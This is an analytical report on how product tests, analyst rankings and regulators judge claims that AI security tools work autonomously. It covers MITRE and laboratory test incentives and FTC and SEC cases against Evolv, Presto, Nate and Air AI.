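Field Effect (2026), which sells managed detection and response, announced in May that it would take part in the new round of ATT&CK Evaluations. No results from that round had appeared by December 5, 2026. The results of the previous two rounds came out around December 10.

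### What the results say about autonomy

After the 2022 round, SentinelOne (2022) said its result "validates our ability to provide autonomous security across the enterprise". Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One™ Stacks Up Against Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda* (2025) says the 2025 evaluation required "autonomous, correlated" detections. The results support part of SentinelOne's claim. Its product blocked the attack in all nine tests, which is good evidence that it can stop similar attacks without waiting for an analyst.

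For detection, the "delayed" label is the closest thing to a measure of human help. Palo Alto Networks says it means a person had to add something before the detection met MITRE's criteria. SentinelOne gives a similar explanation but also mentions delays while a product sends data to the cloud or another tool for analysis. Shen and colleagues define the label only by lateness. An absence of delays therefore suggests that a product raised its alerts without human help, but a delay doesn't necessarily mean that a person was involved.

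The evaluations show much less about whether a company can stop checking a product's decisions. In the example of the stolen account, they could show whether a product detected the 3 a.m. login and the mail-forwarding rule, and whether it blocked the intruder. But an AI SOC agent does most of its work after that first alert, and MITRE's enterprise rounds do not measure how many attacks a product wrongly dismisses when it sorts through a queue of real and false alerts.

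The tests of harmless activity can expose a badly oversensitive product, but they are also too small to justify unsupervised blocking. Suppose a product wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless activities. It would have about a three in four chance of handling 30 such activities without a mistake, and its vendor could then advertise "zero false positives". At a company with 10,000 similar activities a day, the same product would wrongly block about 100 of them.

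Human work during preparation can also make a product look more independent than it will be for a customer. Shen and colleagues found that only four products in the 2022 round detected techniques closely tied to the local environment, such as stealing passwords from a browser, without extra effort. In an ordinary company, the customer's staff or consultants have to do that tuning and keep doing it as the company's systems change.

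MITRE's separate evaluations of managed services come closer to testing investigation, because these services investigate attacks for their customers. Microsoft entered Defender Experts for XDR, which includes human analysts, in the second round. Results for such services can't show how well the software would do alone. The notice for the 2026 enterprise round describes a test of how products detect and stop attackers, so better scoring alone would not extend the test to investigation.

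MITRE could measure autonomy more directly by running a managed-service test twice, once with the vendor's analysts and once without them. Both runs would need the same mix of attacks and harmless alerts. The difference between the runs in wrongly closed alerts and wrongful blocks would show how much the service depends on the analysts.

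## Who pays for product tests and rankings

Buyers who want more evidence than MITRE provides can turn to commercial laboratories that test security products and to research firms that rank vendors. Vendors supply much of the money for both. This funding can affect which products enter a test, what settings they use and which results buyers see, even when the results are accurate.

### How the laboratories earn their money

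A tester can operate without vendors' money. *Our statement of editorial independence*, from the British consumer group Which?, explains that member subscriptions provide most of the funding for its tests. Which? also buys products as any shopper would, so no company can prevent a test. This model is harder to apply to products that protect a company's whole network, because tests of them have far fewer potential subscribers, the tester must accept the products' licenses, and setup often requires the vendor's engineers.

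SE Labs, a London testing company, explains in *Public and private testing* that it pays for its public comparisons of rival products by selling consultancy to vendors. Vendors pay directly for reports on single products. Most of its testing is private. It refuses to publish comparisons sponsored by one of the competitors, because readers would suspect bias. It also publishes nothing about development projects, in which its staff attack a product while the vendor's developers adjust it.

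AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, lets vendors enter its public test series free of charge. Vendors can pay for advice after a test and for the right to use its logos. The laboratory also receives public subsidies. It labels each commissioned test with the name of whoever ordered it.

A laboratory that lets vendors enter its tests for free still has a financial interest in the results if it charges them to use its logo. Vendors that fail have no award to advertise, so the laboratory earns more when more products pass. At a hypothetical price of $20,000 per logo, passing 13 products instead of 11 would earn it another $40,000. Passing every product would eventually make the logo worthless, but a slightly lenient laboratory might keep its reputation for years.

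### Where vendors can influence a result

The two laboratories' rules give vendors several opportunities, some of which also make the tests more accurate.

| Stage | SE Labs | AV-Comparatives |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Vendors buy consultancy or single-product reports | Public series free; vendors may buy advice and logo rights |
| Settings | In its newest program, vendors submit settings like those of typical customers | In its enterprise test, vendors request changes to the default settings |
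| Review | Vendors see detailed data and can point out errors | Vendors get details of the attacks they missed |
| Poor results | Vendors may withhold single-product reports, but not comparisons | Vendors that fail the enterprise test may stay anonymous |
| Advertising | Sells licenses to redistribute reports | Sells licenses to use logos |

Aggressive settings can raise a product's score but also cause more false alarms. AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) lists the settings each named vendor chose. CrowdStrike, for example, had everything enabled and set to the maximum, "Extra Aggressive". Customers can copy the published settings, but they may not want to risk more false alarms.

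AV-Comparatives also discourages extreme settings by including false alarms in its cost estimates. It estimates what each product would cost an imaginary company with 5,000 computers over five years. Wrongly blocking one harmless activity adds $1.76 million, or $352 per computer. Elastic's product made one such mistake, which added more than twice its list price of $167 per computer. ESET's product wrongly reported two or three harmless activities, which added $1,320 per computer. CrowdStrike's product had no false alarms despite its settings. But the harmless activities were typical office and administrative work, so a company with unusual software of its own might see more mistakes.

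The review stage helps laboratories correct errors, but it can also bias scores in the vendor's favor. A vendor has an incentive to dispute errors that lowered its product's score, but none to report errors that raised it. If a test contains five errors of each kind and only the vendor looks for them, the laboratory will correct only the five that lowered the score.

The right to withhold a result has a larger effect. SE Labs makes vendors in a comparison agree to publication before the test starts, but the buyer of a single-product report can decide whether to publish after seeing the result. Suppose a mediocre product has a 20 percent chance of an excellent score in any one test. A vendor that pays for three independent tests and publishes only the best has a 49 percent chance of having an excellent score to advertise. SE Labs warns that readers of a sponsored comparison might wonder how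 many unpublished tests came before it. Readers could ask the same about single-product reports, and SE Labs' five published rules set no limit on repeat tests.

Awards can rest partly on results that buyers never see. Sophos (2026) advertised three awards from SE Labs, which bases them on private assessments as well as public tests.

AV-Comparatives also keeps some failures private. Its *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) names the nine products that earned certification, but not those that failed. Its *Press Releases* describes a similar rule for a November 2025 firewall test. A buyer who doesn't find a product on such a list can't tell whether it failed or never took part.

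### AV-Comparatives' 2026 enterprise test

AV-Comparatives' best-known test of large companies' security software is its yearly Endpoint Prevention and Response test. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reported on September 15 that 11 of 14 products had passed. According to DoNews' *AV-Comparatives 2026企业防护测试揭晓* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news brief, the test used 50 attack scenarios, some built with help from AI. The 11 that passed scored at least 92 percent and received the top certification, "Certified Leader".

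Under the rules of the 2025 round, which also had 50 scenarios, AV-Comparatives divides each attack into three phases: getting into a computer, spreading through the network, and stealing data or doing damage. It records the share of attacks that a product has automatically blocked by the end of each phase and averages the three figures. It does the same for attacks the product reported, then averages the two results to get the score.

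An anonymous product, "Vendor A", blocked 74 percent of attacks by the end of the first phase, 94 percent by the end of the second and all of them by the end of the third. Its blocking average was 89.3 percent, and it failed. All 12 products in that round, including the two that failed, eventually blocked all 50 attacks, so Vendor A could truthfully have advertised "100% prevention". Bitdefender (2026) advertised "100% Prevention" on the day the 2026 results came out. The description fit its 2025 result better, when its product blocked every attack in the first phase.

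AV-Comparatives' test measures one kind of autonomy, since it counts a block only if the product acts without human intervention at any hour. But the 2025 rules excluded hunting for threats in telemetry, and neither this test nor MITRE's enterprise rounds checked whether an AI SOC agent can safely close alerts that nobody reviews.

AV-Comparatives' separate detection test comes closer to a SOC's daily work because it also measures unnecessary alerts. Still, *EDR Detection Validation Test 2026* (2026), AV-Comparatives' 80-page report on Bitdefender's product, has only a one-page section on AI-related features.

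### PIVOT

SE Labs announced the public round of a new testing program, PIVOT (Precise Insight and Visibility of Tactics), in September 2026. Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos are taking part. Palo Alto Networks left MITRE's 2025 round, so buyers should again be able to compare its product with CrowdStrike's in the same test. Microsoft and SentinelOne, which also left, are not among the PIVOT participants named so far.

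The laboratory's hackers imitate known criminal and state-backed groups, following each attack from the first break-in to its end. According to Poireault, testing began in July and was due to finish in October, with results expected in January 2027. The results should show whether each product stops an attack early or raises an alert while the intruder continues.

Several of SE Labs' rules address the complaints about MITRE's evaluations. SE Labs encourages vendors to use settings typical of customer deployments and bans artificial setups. Vendors know when the test period starts and ends, but not when the attacks will occur. SE Labs' *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* adds that vendors don't learn which groups the testers imitate until testing is over. SE Labs ran a private pilot with six vendors, but promises to publish every vendor's full results from the current round.

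SE Labs will also show its evidence to Gartner and Forrester before publication. SE Labs' chief executive, Simon Edwards, told Infosecurity Magazine that security chiefs would then no longer have to choose between believing SE Labs and believing vendors. Their analysts could notice if a published score didn't match the evidence. The strength of this check depends on how closely they look, and both firms also do business with vendors. Vendors see the results early too, which SE Labs says will help them find and close gaps.

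PIVOT does not appear to test unsupervised AI decisions beyond automatic blocking. Edwards cites attacks by autonomous AI agents as a reason for the program, but the program's published measures are what a product prevents and detects, how far the attacker gets, and what defenders can understand afterward. The last one covers how well a product informs an investigation, not whether it could safely close the case alone.

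### What silence should tell a buyer

Economic theory suggests that vendors of good products should welcome voluntary tests. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument in separate papers in 1981. Tests could prevent a market for lemons, in which sellers of good products leave because they can't prove their quality.

Suppose three security products are worth $90,000, $50,000 and $40,000 a year to a company that can't tell them apart. Without tests, the company would pay the average, $60,000, for any of them. The vendor of the best product can gain $30,000 by publishing an accurate test. Buyers then know that an untested product must be one of the other two, which are worth $45,000 on average, so the vendor of the $50,000 product can gain $5,000 by publishing its own result. Only the vendor of the weakest product gains nothing from a test, and buyers can infer from the missing result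 that its product is the one worth $40,000.

Testing costs can stop this process halfway. If a test costs each vendor $10,000 per customer, the best vendor still gains by testing, with $80,000 instead of $60,000. The middle vendor would have only $40,000 left after paying for the test, so it stays silent and charges $45,000, and buyers can no longer tell its product from the worst one.

Inattentive buyers can discourage vendors from disclosing test results even if tests are free. Suppose two in three buyers don't notice that a result is missing and assume an untested product is worth $60,000, while the third is suspicious and offers $45,000. An untested product then attracts an average offer of $55,000, so a vendor whose product is worth $50,000 would lose money by proving it. In laboratory experiments published in 2021, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that participants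 were not suspicious enough of information that others had chosen to withhold.

When a laboratory doesn't name the vendors that fail its test, a vendor's absence from the list of certified products is even harder to interpret. If 20 well-known vendors are missing from the list and two of them took the test and failed, a buyer who knows only this should give each missing vendor a 10 percent chance of having failed, which is too low to rule any of them out. If the laboratory named the two, buyers could avoid them and stop suspecting the other 18, but more vendors might then refuse to be tested.

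The theory also requires that a test was available to vendors. If the main laboratories don't test unsupervised alert triage, a buyer can't infer much from a vendor's lack of results for it.

### Fights over who may test

Some vendors also use their software licenses to forbid customers from publishing test results without permission. Programmers call such a term a "DeWitt clause", after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose 1983 performance tests embarrassed Oracle. Oracle later banned customers from publishing such results.

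Network Associates, which then owned the McAfee antivirus brand, had a similar clause covering both test results and reviews. The company invoked it after the magazine Network World published an unfavorable review of its firewall in 1999. New York's attorney general sued, and in 2003 a state court barred the company from using that language. Vendors reasonably worry about tests by people who set up the product badly, but the power to veto publication also lets them suppress accurate results.

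In February 2017, CrowdStrike asked a federal court to stop the testing company NSS Labs from publishing results for its Falcon product. It argued that NSS Labs had obtained the software improperly and that the test was incomplete. The judge refused, and NSS Labs published a poor rating a few days later.

In 2018 NSS Labs sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include vendors and testers. It accused them of conspiring to avoid testers that didn't follow AMTSO's rules. In May 2019 NSS Labs settled with CrowdStrike and withdrew its test results for CrowdStrike's Falcon, acknowledging that the test was incomplete, the product's blocking features had not been properly switched on, and the results were inaccurate. It dropped the rest of the case later that year.

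The retraction supports CrowdStrike's complaint about the test, although a statement agreed in a settlement is weaker evidence than a court's finding. It doesn't show whether vendors should be able to block tests they dislike. NSS Labs closed in 2020, and a company now using its name has published a method for testing products that protect AI systems from attacks such as hidden instructions that hijack a chatbot.

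Cylance and product testers disagreed about which malware tests should use. The company sold antivirus software that relied on machine learning instead of a list of known malware, and marketed this as AI. It argued that established laboratories used too many familiar samples, which favored older products. Rivals and testers replied that Cylance tried to prevent independent tests and preferred demonstrations with files it had chosen. In 2017 the technology site Ars Technica reported that Cylance had supplied 48 files for a prospective customer's trial, and that several were not malicious.

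Both sides had a point. Machine-learning detectors did much better on new malware in the Oak Ridge contest, so a test with only familiar samples would have hidden their main advantage. But a product that flags any unusual file would look excellent in a test that contains only unusual files. A fair test needs new malware, old malware and harmless files, all chosen by someone who doesn't sell one of the products.

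AMTSO tried to settle disputes over product tests with common rules. In May 2017 it cited "several recent controversies in published tests" as a reason for a standard (Jacob, 2017, *AMTSO Membership Approves Major Step Forward in Testing Standards*). AMTSO's *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions* (2019) requires testers to notify vendors of a test plan at least five business days in advance. It defines a fair test as one that treats vendors equally, discloses serious conflicts of interest and lets vendors comment without fear of retaliation. It also defines a "golden sample" as a version of a product that is built to do well in tests and never given to ordinary customers.

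The standard improves the testing process but doesn't guarantee accurate results. AMTSO warns that approving a test doesn't mean it endorses the test or vouches for its accuracy, and it does not approve private tests. Vendors also strongly influenced the rules. AMTSO lists the drafting group's 15 members to show its "openness and balance", but ten of them worked for security vendors and only two for testing laboratories, SE Labs and AV-Comparatives. Employees of NSS Labs and Cylance had helped with earlier versions.

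AMTSO's rules allow laboratories to test products whose vendors don't formally take part. AMTSO's *AV-Test Windows Business Test Series 2026* (2026) records that two vendors accepted "Participant" status, which gives them guaranteed rights in return for certain assurances. The German laboratory AV-Test included another 12 vendors that had not accepted it. This makes it harder for vendors to avoid comparison, at least when a laboratory can obtain and set up their products without their help.

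### Analyst firms

Many companies use market reports, such as Gartner's Magic Quadrant and the Forrester Wave, to choose products. Gartner places vendors on a chart according to their "ability to execute" and "completeness of vision". Analysts at both firms draw on questionnaires, briefings, demonstrations and customers' opinions. They don't usually run attacks against the products, so a vendor's description of how autonomous its product is can influence a ranking more than it would a laboratory test.

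Vendors don't pay to appear in Gartner's or Forrester's rankings, but many buy the firms' research and advice. They can also buy the right to distribute a report, which is why so many vendors' websites offer one for free.

Gartner and Forrester both say that a vendor's spending doesn't affect its ranking. Gartner has an ombudsman to handle complaints and restricts analysts from owning shares in companies they cover. Forrester publishes its criteria and may score a vendor that declines to participate, which makes it harder for vendors to avoid a bad result. Both firms also sell to technology buyers, who would have little reason to subscribe if they thought the rankings were for sale.

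Some vendors don't believe these assurances. NetScout, which sells network monitoring tools, sued Gartner in 2014, alleging that it had received a worse ranking because it didn't buy enough of Gartner's services. Connecticut's supreme court ruled for Gartner in 2020 on the ground that the ranking was an opinion protected by free speech law. That ruling is not evidence either way about whether spending influences rankings.

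Selling distribution rights can mislead buyers even if every ranking is honest, because vendors pay to distribute only the reports that rank them highly. Suppose six firms each rank the same ten vendors, and the vendors are so similar that the order is random. Each vendor has a 30 percent chance of placing in the top three of a given report, but an 88 percent chance of doing so in at least one of the six. Almost every vendor could then truthfully advertise itself as a leader. A buyer who reads only the reports on vendors' websites would learn almost nothing about which product is better.

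### When weak products buy seals

Certification can also attract untrustworthy companies. The economist Benjamin Edelman found this in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, a study of the seals that websites paid to display as proof of good privacy practices. He compared sites with and without a seal, using the results of automated checks for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites certified by TRUSTe, 5.4 percent were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of the other sites.

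Edelman attributed this to TRUSTe's lax requirements and to untrustworthy sites having more to gain from looking respectable. Sites with a stricter seal from the Better Business Bureau, an American organization that handles consumer complaints, were slightly safer than average. Paid certification can therefore work if bad companies can't easily pass. In 2014, the US Federal Trade Commission charged that TRUSTe had failed to carry out promised yearly rechecks in more than 1,000 cases, and TRUSTe settled.

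Vendors have a similar incentive if they can choose who evaluates their products. Anderson described how vendors paid for official security evaluations and could shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

Laboratories that run real attacks do much more checking than TRUSTe did, so Edelman's figures don't imply that certified security products are worse than others. But their awards also vary in strictness. AAP's *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026) reports that 15 of 16 products earned AV-Comparatives' business award in July. To earn it, a product had to score at least 90 percent in two protection tests, with no false alarms on business software and fewer than 50 on other harmless software and websites. A buyer could eliminate only one of those 16 products based on the award, and would need the detailed scores to choose among the rest.

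## What regulators have done about false AI claims

Laboratories and analyst firms mostly see what vendors choose to show them, but a regulator can demand internal messages, staffing records and unpublished test results. In the United States, it can also act against a factual claim the vendor had no good evidence for, without proving it false. Regulators have used these powers against sellers of weapons scanners, drive-through ordering systems and automated phone agents, but the companies often paid little or nothing.

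### How the law treats a sales claim

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a buyer who acts reasonably and is material, meaning it could affect the buyer's decision. The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller meant to mislead anyone. The ban also protects organizations that buy products, such as schools and small companies.

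The FTC first determines what an advertisement states and implies, judging by the overall impression, so a footnote seldom corrects a misleading headline. If the advertisement is aimed at specialists, the FTC considers how a reasonable specialist would understand it. A security chief may know that "AI-powered" can mean almost anything, but has no way of knowing whether the vendor's own analysts routinely correct the product's verdicts.

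The seller must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim when making it, which is called substantiation. A later successful test doesn't excuse the original claim. The amount of evidence required depends on the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. A seller who writes "tests prove" must have such tests.

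Boasts that no reasonable buyer would take literally, which lawyers call puffery, need no evidence. The usual dividing line is whether anyone could measure the claim. Applied to AI security products, these general rules would probably work like this:

| Sales claim | Fact or boast | Evidence the vendor should hold |
|---|---|---|
| "The future of security" | Boast | None |
| "Autonomous", with no details | Depends on the rest of the advertisement | Support for whatever a reasonable buyer would take it to mean |
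| "Closes 90 percent of alerts without a person" | Fact | Records that count the vendor's staff as well as the customer's |
| "Cuts labor costs by 70 percent" | Fact | Staffing figures from comparable customers |
| "Independently tested" | Fact | The test, and nothing undisclosed that would undermine its independence |

The word "autonomous" on its own is the hardest to classify. A vendor could argue that it is a boast rather than a factual claim, because the industry has no agreed definition. That argument is much weaker if the vendor also promises on the same page that the buyer won't need a night shift, because the word then has a meaning someone can check.

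### What Evolv promised schools

The clearest case about an AI security product concerns Evolv Express, a walk-through weapons scanner. In November 2024 the FTC accused its maker, Evolv Technologies, of deceptively advertising that the scanner would detect all weapons and ignore harmless personal items. Evolv had also claimed that the scanner was faster and more accurate than a metal detector and cut labor costs by 70 percent. Schools made up half of Evolv's business, and most had multiyear contracts.

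The scanner uses low-frequency electromagnetic fields to detect the size, shape and composition of hidden objects (Ferguson, 2024, *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). Visitors were supposed to walk through without stopping or emptying their pockets. A guard searches only the people the scanner flags, so the promised labor savings depended on a low number of false alarms.

On October 31, 2022, a student at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, walked through an Evolv scanner with a knife and stabbed another student. The knife was seven inches long according to the FTC, and more than nine according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The district had spent $3.7 million on scanners for 13 schools. Its superintendent, Brian Nolan, told the BBC that staff later found three more knives in other schools that had the scanners, each time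 because someone had reported the student.

After the stabbing, school officials raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the FTC says the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. Gizmodo, citing the FTC's court filing, reports that this was double the earlier rate. Gizmodo also reports that Evolv scanners had missed an off-duty police officer's gun and flagged a student's lunchbox.

To see how false alarms affect staffing, suppose 1,000 students arrive within half an hour and each search takes 30 seconds. At a 25 percent false alarm rate, the school needs five guards to make 250 searches. At 50 percent, it needs nine. To save 70 percent of its labor, a school with nine guards would keep about three, who could search at most 180 students in that half hour. The false alarm rate would therefore have to stay below 18 percent.

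A more sensitive scanner misses fewer weapons but raises more false alarms, so a vendor needs evidence for both claims at the same setting. Otherwise it could support "detects knives" with a test at high sensitivity and "few false alarms" with a test at low sensitivity, although no customer could have both at once. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to catch more knives. It warned that the scanner would still miss some, that false alarms would increase and that schools might need more staff. It also advised schools to add conveyor belts so that staff could divert harmless items by hand. The FTC argued that this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on.

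The district replaced the Proctor scanners with ten metal detectors, but Nolan said it couldn't afford to replace the scanners in its other 12 schools. Evolv had meanwhile changed the promise on its homepage from "Weapons-Free Zones" to "Safe Zones" and then to "Safer Zones".

### A test report that was not fully independent

Evolv had evidence of the scanner's weakness with knives before the stabbing. In 2021 it let the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security, based at the University of Southern Mississippi, test the scanner at a stadium in Ohio. The center's public report gave the scanner 2.84 out of 3. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, a longer private report gave it 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, which it had missed in 42 percent of 24 walk-throughs. The research firm IPVM obtained the private report through a public records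 request.

With ten misses in only 24 attempts, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 63 percent. Even one miss disproves Evolv's claim to detect "all weapons". A perfect result wouldn't have proved the claim, because a scanner that misses one knife in ten still has an 8 percent chance of catching 24 in a row. In the same test, the scanner detected many types of gun every time, so Evolv could have made a narrower claim about guns with much better support. That claim would still have needed exceptions, because NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv 'made false claims,' 'misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* reports that the scanner missed two very small handguns.

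Emails obtained by IPVM show that an Evolv employee marked up a draft of the report, deleting the conclusion that "knives were not consistently detected" and the low score for large knives. NCS4 told the BBC that it had not let Evolv edit the report directly and had used tracked changes only to collect feedback. Evolv nevertheless described NCS4 in its marketing as a "trusted, fully independent third party".

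This description led to a second charge of deception, that Evolv had advertised the report as independent without telling buyers about its part in it. According to Ferguson's summary of the complaint, Evolv did not disclose that it had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences. Each of these might be acceptable if disclosed. SE Labs and AV-Comparatives also show vendors their results before publication, and an engineer who knows a product can improve a test.

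Evolv didn't dispute the private report's conclusions. It told the BBC that it informed customers of the scanner's limits privately because publishing them would help attackers. This is a good reason not to publish which knives the scanner misses, but it doesn't justify a public claim to detect everything. Evolv could have published an overall miss rate without naming any weapon. Private warnings also seem to have failed in Utica, where Nolan said the district learned from its own investigation that the scanner "was not designed to detect knives".

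In a February 2024 press release, Evolv listed the UK government's National Protective Security Authority among the testers that had found its scanner highly effective. The BBC found that the authority doesn't do this kind of testing, according to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*. Evolv then changed the wording to say that an independent company had "tested and validated" the scanner against the authority's standards. That company, Metrix NDT, said it had run tests but had not validated anything, because judging the results was not its job.

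### What the settlement required

The five commissioners voted unanimously to bring the case and settle it. A federal magistrate judge signed the order on December 5, 2024. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations, so no court has decided whether they were true.

Under the terms in the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), Evolv may still make claims about weapons detection, although some news reports described the terms as a ban on such claims. The claims must not be misleading, and Evolv must already have "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated that evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts.

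The order covers claims about detection, false alarms, screening speed, labor costs and test results. It lists detecting weapons, ignoring harmless items, and doing both at once as three separate claims, so Evolv needs evidence that the scanner can do both together. The order also covers claims about the use of AI or other automated systems, and it applies to claims that Evolv implies or makes through a product's name. A similar order against a security vendor could therefore cover a name that implied too much autonomy, like "AutonoDrive" in the driving experiment.

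For ten years, Evolv must keep records, including customer complaints and every distinct advertisement. FTC staff may also pose as customers to check what its salespeople promise. This is useful because a salesperson can make a claim in a meeting that never appears on a website.

Certain schools that had signed contracts with Evolv between April 1, 2022 and June 30, 2023 got 60 days to cancel. Schools did not qualify if they had run a trial of at least 30 days before buying, bought 15 or more scanners, or installed additional ones more than 45 days after the first. Those that canceled owed nothing for the period after cancellation, but Evolv did not have to refund any money or pay a fine.

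These exclusions seem to assume that such customers had a fair chance to discover the scanner's limits. That is reasonable for false alarms, which a school would notice within days, but less convincing for missed knives, because a 30-day trial in which nobody finds a knife looks the same whether the scanner works or not. The right to cancel also depends on the contract's date. The BBC reports that Utica's school board bought its scanners in March 2022, and if the district signed the contract that month, it had no right to cancel under the order.

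The commissioners disagreed about the right to cancel as a remedy. The FTC had sued under a section of its founding law that allows injunctions against current or imminent violations. In 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that this section doesn't let the FTC recover money for past violations. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak supported the complaint but argued that a right to cancel rewrites a contract and works like a refund of future payments (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Congress had allowed such remedies under a different section, which has its own conditions.

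Ferguson thought the remedy was barely within the FTC's power. He reasoned that Evolv was still violating the law because it continued to hold customers to contracts it had allegedly won by deception. An order to stop enforcing those contracts applied only to the future, while undoing them would also have meant returning money. Ferguson's distinction is persuasive for a subscription with years left to run, but such an order doesn't help a customer who has already paid in full.

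### Evolv after the order

Evolv said it disagreed with the allegations and was pleased the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The company told NBC Chicago that the inquiry concerned only how it had described the scanner in past marketing. The FTC did act against the claims rather than the sale of the scanner. But according to Ferguson's summary, the complaint also alleged that the scanner did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, which is a serious criticism of its effectiveness.

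Evolv also argues that it designed the scanner to detect guns and other weapons of mass casualty, and that the scanner catches many knives as well. This may be accurate, but Evolv's chief executive said in 2021 that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

Many customers were satisfied with the scanner. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* quotes Lawrence Fernandez, safety director of a school district that wanted to buy more scanners, as saying the FTC's findings don't "mean anything to us because we work with Evolv every day". Guards who use the scanner daily can judge its queues and false alarms, but they don't see the weapons it misses. StateScoop reports that the Legal Aid Society, which represents poor New Yorkers, called a pilot of the scanners "objectively a failure" because of the false alarms.

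Evolv's own numbers also don't show how many weapons its scanners miss. Evolv's *Building Safer Experiences for Millions Worldwide* advertises that the scanners tagged more than 5,000 firearms and 3,000 knives in schools in the first half of 2026, during 173 million visits. Those 3,000 knife detections would mean nearly 2,200 missed knives if the scanners still caught only 58 percent, as in the 2021 test, but about 160 if they now catch 95 percent.

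Later tests could settle this, but few people can read the reports. Evolv lists evaluations by the Transportation Security Administration, a Department of Homeland Security laboratory in 2025 and the National Safe Skies Alliance in 2024, plus one by Metrix NDT that it commissioned. The Homeland Security and Safe Skies reports are available only to authorized organizations, and customers can see the Metrix report only after signing a confidentiality agreement. Evolv gives no results with the list and notes that weapons detection has no universal standard. A school considering the scanner should ask for all the reports it is entitled to and check which sensitivity setting the testers used.

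### Presto's hidden order takers

The cases closest to autonomy-washing come from agencies that protect investors. The best documented is *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), a settled order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Presto sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company told investors that the system eliminated "human order taking".

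The first version of Presto's own technology converted a driver's speech to text and showed the text to workers abroad, mainly in the Philippines and India. A worker had to enter every order, and the system converted the confirmation back into speech. Presto began testing a more advanced version in June 2023, but workers still entered about 70 percent of its orders.

Presto also reported a "non-intervention" rate above 95 percent, but it counted only interventions by the restaurant's employees. If workers abroad entered all 100 orders and restaurant staff stepped in on four, the rate would be 96 percent even though a person had handled every order. Presto later disclosed that its own technology averaged 85 percent even by this method. An AI SOC vendor could produce an equally misleading figure by leaving out its own analysts.

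Presto's executives knew about the problem, and in January 2023 one of them complained internally that the company was advertising high accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work". An analyst who covered the stock had understood "non-intervention" to mean no human involvement. Presto did not explain its use of workers until late 2023, after learning of the SEC's investigation.

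The SEC found that Presto had violated securities law and ordered it to stop. Presto agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings. One of the violations requires only negligence, not intent to deceive. The SEC imposed no fine after considering the company's finances and cooperation. By then, Nasdaq had delisted Presto's shares.

These facts support a much stronger conclusion about autonomy than the Evolv case does, because there is a record of whether a person typed the order, and the company knew the answer when it made the claim. A claim that a scanner detects "all weapons" is harder to judge because the result depends on tests, settings and samples.

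### The case against Nate's founder

Prosecutors have made similar allegations in a criminal case. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, an April 2025 announcement by the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes an indictment of Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. Saniger, who raised more than $40 million, told investors that Nate's AI completed online purchases "without human intervention", except in unusual cases. Prosecutors allege that the true automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call center made the purchases by hand.

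The alleged concealment distinguishes this case from an overoptimistic forecast. According to the prosecutors, Saniger restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and told employees to keep the figure secret, on the pretext that it was a trade secret. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law firm's review of such cases, adds an allegation that Nate prioritized investors' own orders to make its service look seamless. If so, an investor who tested the app would have seen better service than an ordinary customer, much like a buyer who sees only a vendor's prepared demonstration.

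These allegations have not been proved. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and the court set a status conference for November 5, 2026. Quinn Emanuel describes the case as the first of its kind to head toward a trial instead of a settlement. A verdict would help define how loosely a company can use the word "automated", which settlements without admissions of wrongdoing leave unclear.

Other SEC cases concern exaggerated AI claims more generally. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $225,000 and $175,000 to settle charges that they had advertised AI abilities they didn't have. The SEC also accused the former head of Kubient, an advertising technology company, of inventing results for AI software meant to detect advertising fraud. He pleaded guilty in a related criminal case about accounting fraud and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. His is the only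 conviction among these cases, and it doesn't establish a rule about AI advertising.

### Claims made to business customers

The FTC has also pursued companies that promised businesses an AI replacement for workers. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, alleging that the company had claimed its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service representatives (FTC, 2025). Air AI sold the product together with business coaching and licenses to resell its services. CFO Dive reports that, according to the complaint, customers lost a total of about $19 million.

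Air AI settled in 2026. The National Law Review reports an $18 million judgment, but the court would suspend most of it because the defendants couldn't pay, leaving $50,000 for customers. The proposed order would also ban Air AI and its operators from selling business opportunities and, according to the FTC, from making false claims about any product or service.

The Air AI case is less useful as a precedent on autonomy than the phrase "replace human representatives" suggests, because many of the allegations concern promises about earnings and refunds that the company didn't pay. A company that sold a working but overrated agent and honored its refund policy would be in a much stronger position.

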